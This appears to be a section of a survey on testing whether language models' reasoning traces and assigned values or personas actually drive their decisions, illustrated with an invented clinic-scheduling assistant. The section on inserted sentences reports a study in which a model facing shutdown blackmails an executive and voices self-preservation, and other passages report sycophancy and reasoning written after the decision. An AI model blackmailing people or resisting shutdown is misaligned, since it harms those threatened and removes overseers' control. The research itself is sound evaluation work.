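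This kind of test goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered its reasoning traces in four ways. They cut the trace after each sentence and asked for an answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, paraphrased the beginning of the trace, or replaced the whole trace with dots.

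With the full trace, the model gave a different answer than it did without one more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from having more text to process. Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the exact wording carried little hidden information.

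| Edit | Example from the invented clinic | What a changed booking suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop after step 2 and ask for the booking | The later steps affect the booking |
| Deletion | Remove step 2, keep step 3 and continue | The booking depends on having the efficiency scores in the trace |
| Replacement | Swap the weights in step 3 and continue | The assistant uses the weights in its trace |
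| Resampling | Go back to the end of step 2, let the assistant continue many times, and compare the different third steps it writes | The booking depends on what the assistant writes at that point |
| Placebo | Change step 3 to "Fairness carries the greater weight, 70 as against 30" | The booking depends on the wording, or any edit disturbs it |

The placebo edit rewords the trace without changing its meaning, so it measures how much of an effect comes from editing the text at all. The evaluator also needs repeated continuations of the unedited trace as a baseline. Suppose the invented assistant books Ana in 96 of 100 unedited continuations, 94 of 100 after the placebo edit and 40 of 100 after the swap. The swap lowers her bookings by 56 percentage points and the placebo edit lowers them by 2, a difference of 54 points.

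A changed answer supports only the modest conclusion that the model isn't ignoring its reasoning, which is how *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) interprets it. In that study, models changed their answers much more often after a corrupted step when they had split the question into sub-questions than when they had reasoned in one piece, so the format of the reasoning also matters.

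### Following, correcting or staying put

After the swap, the invented assistant may follow the edited step and book Ben. If it does, its answer depends on that step. But the system prompt still gives fairness a weight of 70, so a line in the assistant's own reasoning has overridden the clinic's instruction.

The assistant may instead write "Wait, the clinic weighs fairness at 70" and book Ana. The booking hasn't changed, so a simple count would show no effect from the step. But the assistant has checked the trace against its instruction and restored the assigned weights. A clinic would want this if a faulty tool had put the wrong weights into the trace.

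The assistant may also book Ana without comment. It could have taken the right weights from the system prompt, or it could always book whoever has waited longer. The evaluator can distinguish these explanations by varying the weights in the prompt and in the trace independently.

| Weights in the prompt | Weights in the trace | Assistant that follows the prompt | Assistant that follows the trace | Assistant that always books the longer-waiting patient |
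|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 70:30 | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| 70:30 | 30:70 | Ana | Ben | Ana |
| 30:70 | 70:30 | Ben | Ana | Ana |
| 30:70 | 30:70 | Ben | Ben | Ana |

To test whether the assistant reacts only to which value has the larger weight, the evaluator can use the invented case of Carla and Dev and change the weights in the trace from 70:30 to 80:20. Fairness still has the larger weight, but the slot should now go to Carla instead of Dev, because her two-point lead on fairness is worth 1.6 and his six-point lead on the other value is worth 1.2.

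It is hard to tell a correction from a silent recovery. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a language model judge to sort continuations into these same three outcomes. Depending on its instructions, the judge labelled between 4.0 and 89.2 percent of the continuations that hadn't followed the error as silent. Two human annotators, who almost always agreed with each other, classed many of the supposed corrections as silent. The clinic should count a correction only when the assistant explicitly rejects the edited weights.

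### Difficulty

Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning trace and made it continue from there. They generated 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B in the main experiment and repeated it with two other small models.

| Questions | Gemma's accuracy before the edit | Gemma followed the error | Llama-3.1-8B followed the error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B followed the error |
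|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The corrupted step usually didn't mislead Gemma when the questions were easy for it. The question sets differed in the kind of edit as well as in difficulty, so Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations of edit and question set. Altered numbers misled Gemma in 3.9 percent of continuations on school mathematics and 64.5 percent on hard multi-step arithmetic. Misleading statements in words did so in 6.5 and 18.6 percent, respectively.

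In the study's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8 percent. These figures overstate how well the study isolated difficulty, because it measured difficulty by which set a question came from, and the sets differ in other ways. The comparison within general knowledge is better evidence because all those questions had the same format. Gemma followed the error in 7.5 percent of continuations on high-school psychology but 53.7 percent on global facts. The figure for hard reasoning is probably too high. In a random sample from that set, human annotators found that 24 percent of continuations followed the error, compared with 44 percent according to the original labels.

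The invented clinic's arithmetic takes two multiplications and an addition per patient, which a current model can probably do without writing anything down. An assistant that applies the weights perfectly may therefore ignore an edited trace. To make the assistant rely on the trace, the clinic could use cases with more patients and more values. It should also edit early steps as well as late ones, since Gemma followed 33.5 percent of errors a quarter of the way through a trace but only 22.5 percent of errors three quarters of the way through.

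### Editing a weighted rubric

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published test to swapping the clinic's weights. In one of its four tasks, models graded chemistry answers by marking rubric items true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then giving a total. The researchers flipped some of the marks and asked for the total again. Because the marks determine the total, each edit had only one correct result.

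Averaged over twelve models, the total matched the model's own rubric about 63 percent of the time before the edit, but only 46 percent of the time both before and after it. For the best model, Qwen3-32B, the figures were 85 and 75 percent. Some of these failures may be addition errors, and most of the problem disappeared when the models passed the rubric to an external tool that did the calculation.

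The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that repaired one. An evaluator who only inserts wrong weights could therefore overestimate how well staff can fix the assistant's reasoning by correcting its trace. The clinic should also collect traces in which the assistant misstated its weights, insert the correct ones and see whether the booking improves. Somov and colleagues flipped the items but did not change their point values, and they switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, so their rates are only a rough guide to what the clinic would find.

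### Changing the text or the internal activity

When an edited step changes the answer, the model may simply be rereading the altered transcript. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with interventions inside the model on the same problems, which were chains of two to six lookups among made-up names. The model wrote down the name it found at each step.

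The text test replaced one of the names in the model's written reasoning with another and let the model continue. The internal test left the text alone and replaced the model's activity at that name with activity recorded when it had written the other name. Either test counted as a success only if the final answer changed to the specific answer that the substitute implied.

With Qwen3-4B, text edits succeeded 88.2 percent of the time and internal edits 76.9 percent. Internal edits at random positions succeeded 11.3 percent of the time. On matched items, 111 answers changed as predicted only after the text edit and 14 only after the internal edit. The gap between text and internal edits was 20.2 percentage points with two lookups and 6.6 with six.

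Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model's computation relies on its stated steps, and that evaluators should treat the results as upper bounds. But part of the gap between the two methods' results may come from failures of the internal method. When they used it to replace the original fact in the prompt, which should nearly always change the answer, it did so only 83 percent of the time.

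Their results also don't show written steps mattering more as problems get harder. For Qwen3-4B, the success rate of internal edits stayed between 75 and 79 percent at every length. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six. Both the tasks and the scoring differ from Jia and Mu's. Jia and Mu's labels largely treated a wrong final answer as a sign that the model had followed the error, and models make more unrelated mistakes on hard questions. The clinic example has the same problem with only two patients, because the model could book Ben by accident. With five patients, the swapped weights would favor one particular patient, and the model would be less likely to choose that patient by accident.

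### Steps written after the decision

A model may settle on an answer early and keep writing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated when this happened in nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At each step, the researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate the probability it gave the correct answer, and compared this with whether the trace had stated that answer yet. The two agreed at 61.9 percent of steps on average. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0 percent were steps where the internal signal had settled but the trace continued.

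They then tested whether the answer depended on those steps. When they cut the trace at one of them and asked for an answer, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same trace at a random step. Much of this advantage comes from choosing the step where the model was surest of the right answer. The advantage over cutting at a nearby step was 2.8 points.

A second test replaced one step of the trace with text from another problem and left the rest intact. Replacing a step written after the answer had settled lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and replacing a different step lowered it by about 2 points. But on one set of logic problems, replacing a step written after the answer seemed to have settled lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so such steps may still affect the answer.

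In the invented clinic example, truncating the trace can help show whether the assistant decides early. Carla and Dev are a better test pair than Ana and Ben, because at 70:30 Carla's longer wait isn't enough to get her the slot. If the assistant picks Carla when the trace is cut off after the fairness scores, but Dev when it is cut off after the totals, the later steps probably affect the answer. If it picks Dev from the start, it may have done the weighing without writing it down. If it picks Carla throughout, even after writing totals that favour Dev, the written calculation doesn't affect its answer.

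### Which traces to count

Evaluators often test only traces that led to a correct answer, as Jia and Mu did, because an error is easier to trace from a correct starting point. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how this choice affects the score. They gave GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic tasks, changed one intermediate value in each and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer. Although they edited the task rather than the model's trace, the selection problem is the same.

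| Original answer | Tasks | Responded correctly to the edit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 515 | 299 | 58.1% |
| Wrong | 485 | 208 | 42.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 507 | 50.7% |

Counting only the tasks that the model first got right raises the score by 7.4 percentage points. In general:

bias = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

*A* is 1 if the model responds correctly to the edit, and *C* is 1 if its original answer was right. Their covariance, which measures how much the two vary together, is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.038. Dividing by 0.515 gives a bias of 0.074. The bias would be zero if success on the original task were unrelated to success after the edit.

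The three other models that made mistakes also had positive gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, though two of them were too small to distinguish from chance. Pan and Pan counted unreadable responses as failures, which enlarged the gaps. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8 percent of the gap, partly because the model did better on both versions of the simplest tasks.

They recommend scoring every trace when each edit has a known right answer, and note that most tasks in ordinary language don't provide one. In the invented clinic, the scores and weights determine the right booking, so the test should include the traces in which the assistant wrongly booked Ben. Dropping them would remove many of the cases where the assistant had trouble with its weights.

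### Text the model would not have written

An assistant told to weigh fairness at 70 would rarely write "efficiency counts for more here" on its own. Inserting that sentence into its reasoning may therefore show how it handles strange text and reveal little about how it normally reasons. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the inserted text at the start of the trace, so that the model continues as if it had written the text itself. This makes the insertion less obvious, but the content may still be something the model would never write.

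*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the source of an inserted sentence matters. In a fictional scenario where an AI system facing shutdown can blackmail an executive, the researchers added sentences to the model's reasoning that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or written by the same model in another context had little effect on the blackmail rate. The researchers then had the model rewrite its reasoning from the chosen point many times and kept the sentences that expressed the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail entirely.

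Handwritten text can therefore make a trace look less important than it is, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that text edits make it look more important. These findings are compatible because the first compares handwritten text with the model's own, while the second compares text with internal activity. But an evaluator can't always treat the effect of a handwritten edit as an upper bound on the trace's importance. The advantage of resampled sentences may also come partly from their content, since a sentence chosen for expressing doubt can also introduce a new plan.

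Models often restate a deleted idea later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it no longer reappeared and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Removing statements that set out a plan had a larger effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) likewise found that planning sentences, and sentences in which a model manages its uncertainty, influenced what followed more than calculations or recalled facts did.

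"Fairness comes first at this clinic" may have as little effect as the statements about self-preservation. To test this with text the assistant generates itself, the evaluator can have it continue many times from the end of step 2. Some continuations will begin with Ana's long wait and others with the empty minutes. If the bookings differ between the two groups, what the assistant writes next matters. This method will probably never produce fully reversed weights, so the evaluator still needs the handwritten swap and should report the two results separately.

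### From checkable answers to value trade-offs

Most of these studies used arithmetic, logic, lookups or exam questions, where one can check what answer an edit should lead to. Applying their methods to trade-offs between values extends them to a different kind of question, and the rates they report may not hold there.

Some evidence comes from decisions that involve values. *MoReBench* (2025) replaced models' reasoning about moral dilemmas with an expert's, which either supported the model's original choice or opposed it. The supporting version was the baseline, since it changed the text without arguing for a different action. *MoReBench* concludes that the content of the reasoning can materially influence the action. But the experiment replaced all of the reasoning, so a model could have followed a persuasive argument without using any particular value or weight.

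Macar and colleagues also studied hiring decisions, and found that a reasoning trace can affect the answer and still hide a cause of it. Qwen3-8B judged eight résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences in its traces accounted for 77.5 percent of the gap between its decisions for Black women and white men. The names apparently affected what the model wrote, which in turn affected whom it chose to interview. This estimate comes from a regression, not from editing the traces.

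*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested models that tend to act against their own moral judgment. Reasoning about what was at stake moved their choices back toward that judgment more than an unrelated task of the same length did. In OLMo-3, this reasoning lowered the probability of the violating choice by 7.7 percentage points relative to the unrelated task, although the length limit cut off most of the reasoning. Naming the moral norm alone had about a third of the effect of reasoning. Reasoning also made violations less likely when the researchers removed the pressure to commit them, so part of its effect may be a general increase in caution.

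Researchers could run the same comparisons in the invented clinic. They would start the assistant's trace with a full weighing of the two patients, with only the sentence "Fairness counts for 70 and efficiency for 30", or with an unrelated paragraph as long as the weighing. If the sentence alone changes the bookings as much as the full weighing does, the written arithmetic has no additional effect on them.

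## Testing whether personas and stated values carry over into action

The invented clinic's assistant has so far only chosen which of two patients gets a slot. A real assistant would also write to patients, rearrange the calendar when a doctor falls ill and decide whom to call after a cancellation. A weighting that affects the bookings may not affect these other tasks.

A *transfer test* assigns a model a value or persona once, then measures it in several ways, from direct questions about the value to tasks that don't mention it.

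| Measure | Invented clinic's version | How an assistant could pass without weighing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | "How important is it, from 1 to 6, that people who have waited longer go first?" | It repeats its system prompt |
| Forced choice | "Who gets the slot, Ana or Ben?" | It matches an option to the instruction |
| Free text | "Reply to a patient who asks why her appointment is still weeks away." | It uses the value's vocabulary |
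| Action task | The assistant gets a calendar, 20 requests, five free slots and a booking tool, and must fill the slots by noon | A habit, such as working down the list, happens to give the right bookings |

The instruction stays in the system prompt for every measure, but each measure needs a fresh conversation, because an assistant that has just rated fairness 6 out of 6 may make its later answers consistent with that rating. Each measure also needs a run under the control prompt.

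If the action task shows no effect, either the instruction failed or the task can't detect the value. The clinic can check the task by telling the assistant outright to book whoever has waited longest. If the bookings still don't change, the task doesn't work as a test.

### Personas that appear only in self-reports

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, ran a transfer test with personality traits. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled in questionnaires on self-regulation and the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then did tasks adapted from psychology:

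- **Risk-taking:** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias:** The model pairs names from two social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words.
- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions, half of them altered to include made-up entities, and rates its confidence twice. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
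- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score records whether it switches.

Without any persona, only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For Qwen3-235B, 82 percent of all associations ran in the human direction. The figures for GPT-4o (68 percent) and Claude (64 percent) were not clearly above chance.

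The researchers then told the models to be agreeable and measured sycophancy, or to be self-regulated and measured risk-taking. Their regression used a model's scores to predict whether it had received the persona. For the agreeable persona, the coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness therefore multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (e^3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03.

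Those figures come from one way of writing the persona. Across three versions, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The highest value was statistically significant, but it corresponds to an odds ratio of only 1.38. Risk-taking did not reliably indicate the self-regulated persona in any version.

The personas also changed traits that nobody had assigned. Self-reported conscientiousness was a stronger sign of the self-regulated persona than self-regulation was, and models with that persona reported less openness and agreeableness.

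### Whether the tasks measured the traits

These results count against the personas only if an agreeable character would give in more often. To support that link, Han and colleagues cite a psychology paper whose title concerns agreeableness and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. That ability is different from changing a moral judgment under pressure. An agreeable character could tell the user "I see why you feel that way" and keep the same answer. The card game has a similar problem because a self-controlled player might turn over the number of cards with the best expected return, which could be more than the model usually turns over.

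The choice of tasks also made transfer harder to find. Han and colleagues picked sycophancy and risk-taking for the persona experiment because those tasks had given the most counterintuitive results without personas. Self-reported agreeableness was already only weakly related to sycophancy in these models, so raising it was unlikely to change their sycophancy much. The models also answered without reasoning first.

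The experiment is still good evidence that a questionnaire can't replace a behavioural test, but it's weaker evidence that personas don't affect behaviour. An assigned weighting is easier to test because the clinic's definitions imply particular bookings, so testers don't have to establish how fair-minded people play card games.

### Effects that predict new questions but not new settings

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested whether persona effects transfer across questions, models and prompts. Each prompt described a person in a short statement, such as "A core value that guides your choices is fairness", and then asked for a choice between A and B. They varied 57 attributes, including age, risk tolerance and religious belief, one at a time. They used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had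 a base version, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

They measured a persona's effect as a difference in log-odds:

effect = log-odds of choosing A with one attribute value − log-odds of choosing A with another

In an invented example, the base version of the clinic's model books Ana 73 percent of the time when the prompt gives fairness as the person's core value, and 50 percent of the time when it gives efficiency. The log-odds are 1 and 0, so the effect, which is the difference between them, is 1. After training, the rates are 88 and 50 percent, so the effect is 2. Training has multiplied the effect by 2, and Zhou and colleagues call this multiplier a *gain*.

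Describing the person as cautious instead of bold might also have an effect of 1 in the base version, but only 0.5 after training. If one gain had to cover both attributes, the best compromise would be 1.25. On a new booking where the core value has an effect of 0.6 in the base version, the core value's own gain predicts an effect of 1.2 after training, while the shared gain predicts 0.75. Comparing both predictions with the trained model's answers shows whether training changed the two attributes' effects in different, predictable ways.

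The researchers estimated gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. Separate gains clearly beat a shared one for only two of the seven pairs, and they reduced the squared error by only about 8 percent for OLMo-3 and 6 percent for Qwen2.5.

Gains estimated on one pair were little help in predicting another. In 40 of 42 transfers, they predicted worse than a single shared gain estimated on the new pair, even after an adjustment for overall strength. The difference was significant in 29. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought almost no improvement.

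Rewording the prompt also made old estimates less useful. In all six pairs tested, gains re-estimated on the new wording predicted better than old gains with their strength adjusted. The old pattern often remained useful when only the sample questions in the prompt or the persona's country changed.

A high similarity between old and new gains can hide this failure. Suppose one model has gains of 1.1 for fairness and 0.9 for caution, and another has 0.9 and 1.1. Their raw gains have a similarity of 0.98 because all four numbers are close to 1, even though training strengthened fairness in the first model and caution in the second. In the study's comparisons between prompts, similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the researchers subtracted the average gain.

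The clinic should therefore estimate the revealed weight again whenever it changes the model or rewrites the system prompt, and test the weighting inside the full prompt. When Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a long profile of a person, the base models showed only 2 to 10 percent of the effect that the trait had by itself. Zhou and colleagues can't say whether the other traits, the length or the position of the sentence caused the drop. These were small models making forced choices, and a numeric rule may hold up better than a personality trait. Still, a 70:30 line that works in a two-sentence test prompt could have much less effect among pages of opening hours and privacy rules.

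### From ratings to choices to free text

Models also have values that nobody assigned, and researchers can use these to test how well one kind of measurement predicts another. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations in several formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers.

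Ratings predicted choices fairly well. Among the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Results for 10 of the 17 met every requirement the researchers had set in advance, including consistency across four collections of situations.

The researchers also ranked Schwartz's ten values by how strongly each model favoured them in each format. The typical correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. A standard 40-item value questionnaire had almost no correlation with the free text (0.04, from 14 configurations). In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, rejected that response in all eight of its comparisons, and then wrote an answer about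 safety and legal options.

Part of this decline probably comes from the measurement. The rankings for ratings and choices both rely on value labels for the same prewritten responses, so they share any labelling errors. The free text had to be labelled separately, and its labels depended heavily on the program that assigned them. One program found no value in almost half of the answers, while another found several in nearly every answer. Chetvergov and colleagues leave open whether a configuration's ratings and writing express the same values, because no configuration had enough labelled text in all four collections to show that they do.

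Models were most consistent in preferring their own words. When they later had to choose between their own answer and a prewritten one, all 17 eligible configurations favoured their own, even though the values in the answers had often drifted. The hypothetical clinic assistant may likewise stand by an earlier booking because it favours its own text. To test the weighting, the clinic should present the case again without the earlier answer.

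### Stated values, reasoning and advice

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used 4,941 requests for advice to test whether a model acts on its values more often if it thinks about them first. For each request, a model stated whether the advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. In separate runs, the model gave its advice either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Other models then labelled the values in the advice.

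The score, macro-F1, averages the F1 score over the three labels. Random labels would score about 0.30. GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered immediately and 0.422 when it reasoned first. On a sample of 500 requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B also scored about 0.04 lower with reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.02 higher. Rakshit and colleagues use the term *pseudo-deliberation* for reasoning that looks principled but doesn't align the response with the stated values.

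The term is stronger than the evidence. The score treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, so a model scores lower if its reasoning favors encouraging achievement but its advice leaves achievement out. GPT-4o often discussed power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of the final text, as a sensible human adviser might. The drop of 0.03 is also small, and the labels agreed only moderately well with human ones (a kappa of 0.62).

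The result seems to conflict with the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, where some models followed an assigned ratio only when they could reason. This is probably because a model can calculate with a ratio. A stated wish to encourage security doesn't specify how much security should count against everything else, so more reasoning can shift the advice in any direction.

Correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. When a group of models compared GPT-4o's advice with its stated values and rewrote it, the score rose from 0.451 to 0.539 after one round and 0.577 after two. Repairing the reasoning and then generating new advice gave a score of at most 0.444, compared with 0.432 without the repair. The rewriting used the same value detector that produced the final score, which probably inflated the gain. But people who compared the versions without knowing which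 was which also preferred the rewritten advice in 65 to 68 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Checking is easier for the clinic, because ordinary software can compare each proposed booking with the 70:30 totals before it goes out.

### Training on value statements

The best evidence of transfer comes from training. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on answers to a survey of 594 statements about Schwartz's values, then tested them on moral disputes and a text game. To lower a value such as security, they trained a model to rate statements about it 1 out of 6, the minimum, and to keep its usual ratings for everything else. As a control, they trained another copy on the same questions with its usual ratings throughout, so the training data for the two copies differed only in the ratings for that value.

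On statements the models hadn't seen, their ratings for the lowered value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, and ratings for other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers then gave the models disputes from a Reddit forum. In one, the narrator has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the narrator.

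The score adds any increase in the probability of the expected verdict and subtracts any increase in the opposite one, with half credit for the remaining verdict. If the expected verdict is "at fault" and training raises its probability from 20 to 30 percent while lowering "not at fault" from 70 to 60, the score is 20 points, although only 10 points of probability have moved. Average scores were 5.1 for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3, so the actual movement may have been about half as large. GPT-4o chose which value each dispute involved and which verdict that value favoured, and human raters found those labels reasonable.

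Conformity was the exception. All three models learned to rate it lower, but their verdicts shifted slightly in the wrong direction, with scores between −2.4 and −3.6. Nie and colleagues suspected that the phrasing of the conformity statements was the cause, since about 75 percent contained words of restraint or upkeep, such as "obey" and "maintain", and only 20 percent contained words of action, such as "pursue" and "improve".

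They tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite the statements, with instructions to preserve the value and its scope, and then retraining the models. With action-oriented conformity statements, the scores rose to between 2.0 and 3.6. They also rewrote active statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism in a more passive style. For example, a statement about setting one's own goals to excel became one about clear goals being important for motivation. The passive versions weakened transfer for every value and model, and Qwen3's universalism score fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

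The changes in both directions are good evidence that phrasing matters. But the rewrites may also have altered the values, since a statement about actively supporting a group's rules is arguably closer to benevolence than one about obeying them. The clinic could compare "Give slots to people who have waited longer" with "Respect the order of the queue", though a difference found in training may not appear in prompts.

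In the text game, which is less like a survey, players choose actions in a story and earn points for reaching goals. Models trained to give achievement a lower rating scored below their controls, by 7.3 points for Qwen3, 3.1 for Llama and 9.6 for Falcon. Tests of knowledge and mathematics showed no collapse in ability, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the lower scores. Training models to give power a lower rating had mixed effects. The survey statements about power mostly concerned legitimate authority, wealth and recognition, whereas the game's measure of power-seeking was based on players' actions.

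The study shows that a change in survey answers can carry over into decisions, but it doesn't show that a sentence in the clinic's system prompt will have the same effect, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

### What personas do to the work itself

A persona can also affect how well a model performs a task. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with known answers, including law, physics and logic puzzles. Telling a model to be an expert in the subject helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert.

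Irrelevant details did more harm. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour significantly changed its score in 14 to 59 percent of tasks, usually for the worse and sometimes by almost 30 percentage points. The measure takes the worst result out of twelve names or six colours, so it overstates the typical effect, but an irrelevant detail shouldn't lower scores that much. Telling models to ignore such details helped only the largest ones.

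In one case from the same study, personas clearly affected the answers. The largest Llama and Gemma models often scored lower when playing a person with little schooling than when playing a graduate, even on questions that didn't mention education. If the clinic's assistant plays a receptionist, the clinic should try several names for her and check that the bookings stay the same.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested eight newer models on real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. They compared the responses to each request with responses to a copy that left out the role. A judge model scored the depth of expert content, and a program checked whether responses followed exact instructions, such as a required number of sentences.

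| Model | Change in expert depth with the role (points) | Change in compliance with exact instructions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Four Qwen3.5 models | +18 to +20 | −25 to −29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11 | −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8 | −20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | −17 |

Adding "as a data scientist" to a request about detecting sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries turned a generic plan into one with specific methods and warnings about giving these patients fluids. So roles can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. Judges from other companies confirmed the overall gain in expert depth. But all eight models became worse at following exact instructions, and differences in length didn't explain the decline. The drop was largest for instructions about content rather than format.

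A 70:30 weighting is also an exact instruction. Ji and colleagues didn't test numeric weights, but their results are a good reason for the clinic to compare the revealed weight with and without the receptionist persona.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, found the opposite effect on instruction following. They induced personality traits by changing the activity of selected neurons in models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compliance with exact instructions rose by an average of 11 to 15 points, but scores on a set of hard reasoning problems fell, by nearly 40 points in the worst case.

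All ten settings had these effects, including the high and low versions of every trait, so personality may not be the cause. If both high and low extraversion improve compliance, extraversion can't be the whole explanation, and disturbing the neurons may have had an effect of its own. Changing an equal number of random neurons would help separate that effect from the effect of the trait. The traits did seem to matter, since high openness scored 11 points above low openness on average. The effects on reasoning had mostly faded at 14 billion parameters. Because the methods and models are so different, these results cast little doubt on the drop that Ji and colleagues found with ordinary prompts.

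### Where transfer succeeds

Transfer has worked best where the value bears directly on what the task measures. For example, achievement matters in a game about earning points, schooling matters in an exam, and the ratio in Yamin and colleagues' triage study compared the two errors that the models had to trade off. Transfer has failed where the link is less direct, such as between agreeableness and giving way on a moral dilemma.

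This pattern may mean that models apply a value only in tasks that resemble the instruction, or that researchers expected the wrong behaviour in the more distant tasks. An assigned weighting can help separate these explanations, because its definitions still imply a right answer when the task looks quite different from the instruction.

Suppose the invented clinic's doctor falls ill, and the assistant must cancel one of two appointments. At 70:30, it should keep the patient with the higher total, so it should cancel Ben's appointment rather than Ana's, and Carla's rather than Dev's. An assistant that picks the longer-waiting patient whenever it has to name someone would cancel both Ana's and Carla's. One that always protects the longer-waiting patient would keep both, which is right for Ana but wrong for Carla.

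With enough pairs, the clinic can estimate a revealed weight from the cancellations and compare it with the one from the bookings. Suppose the weight on fairness is 0.50 in both tasks under the control prompt, and the instruction raises it to 0.68 in bookings but only 0.52 in cancellations. The increase is 0.18 in bookings and 0.02 in cancellations, so only a ninth of the instruction's effect has carried over. The assistant would book Ana ahead of Ben and then, when the doctor fell ill, cancel her appointment and keep Ben's.

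## Looking for the assigned value inside the model

Even if the invented assistant passes every test so far, it may be using a shortcut that fails on cases nobody has tried. An evaluator with access to the model's internal activity can look for what the instruction changed there, undo it and see which bookings change.

An evaluator can look for the assigned value inside a model only if they can download its parameters and run it, so a clinic that rents a closed model can't do this. The internal experiments below all used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most used much smaller ones.

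### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an *activation*. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token. A *direction* is a list of the same length that describes one way an activation can change, with some numbers rising and others falling in fixed proportions.

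The *difference-in-means* method finds a direction for a value by comparing texts that express it with texts that don't:

direction = average activation with the value − average activation without it

If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) with fairness and (2, 3) without it, the direction would be their difference, (3, −1). To measure how far a new activation points that way, we multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in the direction and add the results. An activation of (4, 1) scores 11, and one of (1, 4) scores −1. To steer the model, we add a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs.

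A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from activations, such as whether the prompt gave fairness the larger weight. The weights of a simple probe also form a direction in activation space. *BACH-V* (2026) uses one such direction both to detect a value and to steer the model, then measures how steering changes the probabilities of the model's choices.

### Directions with and without a value prompt

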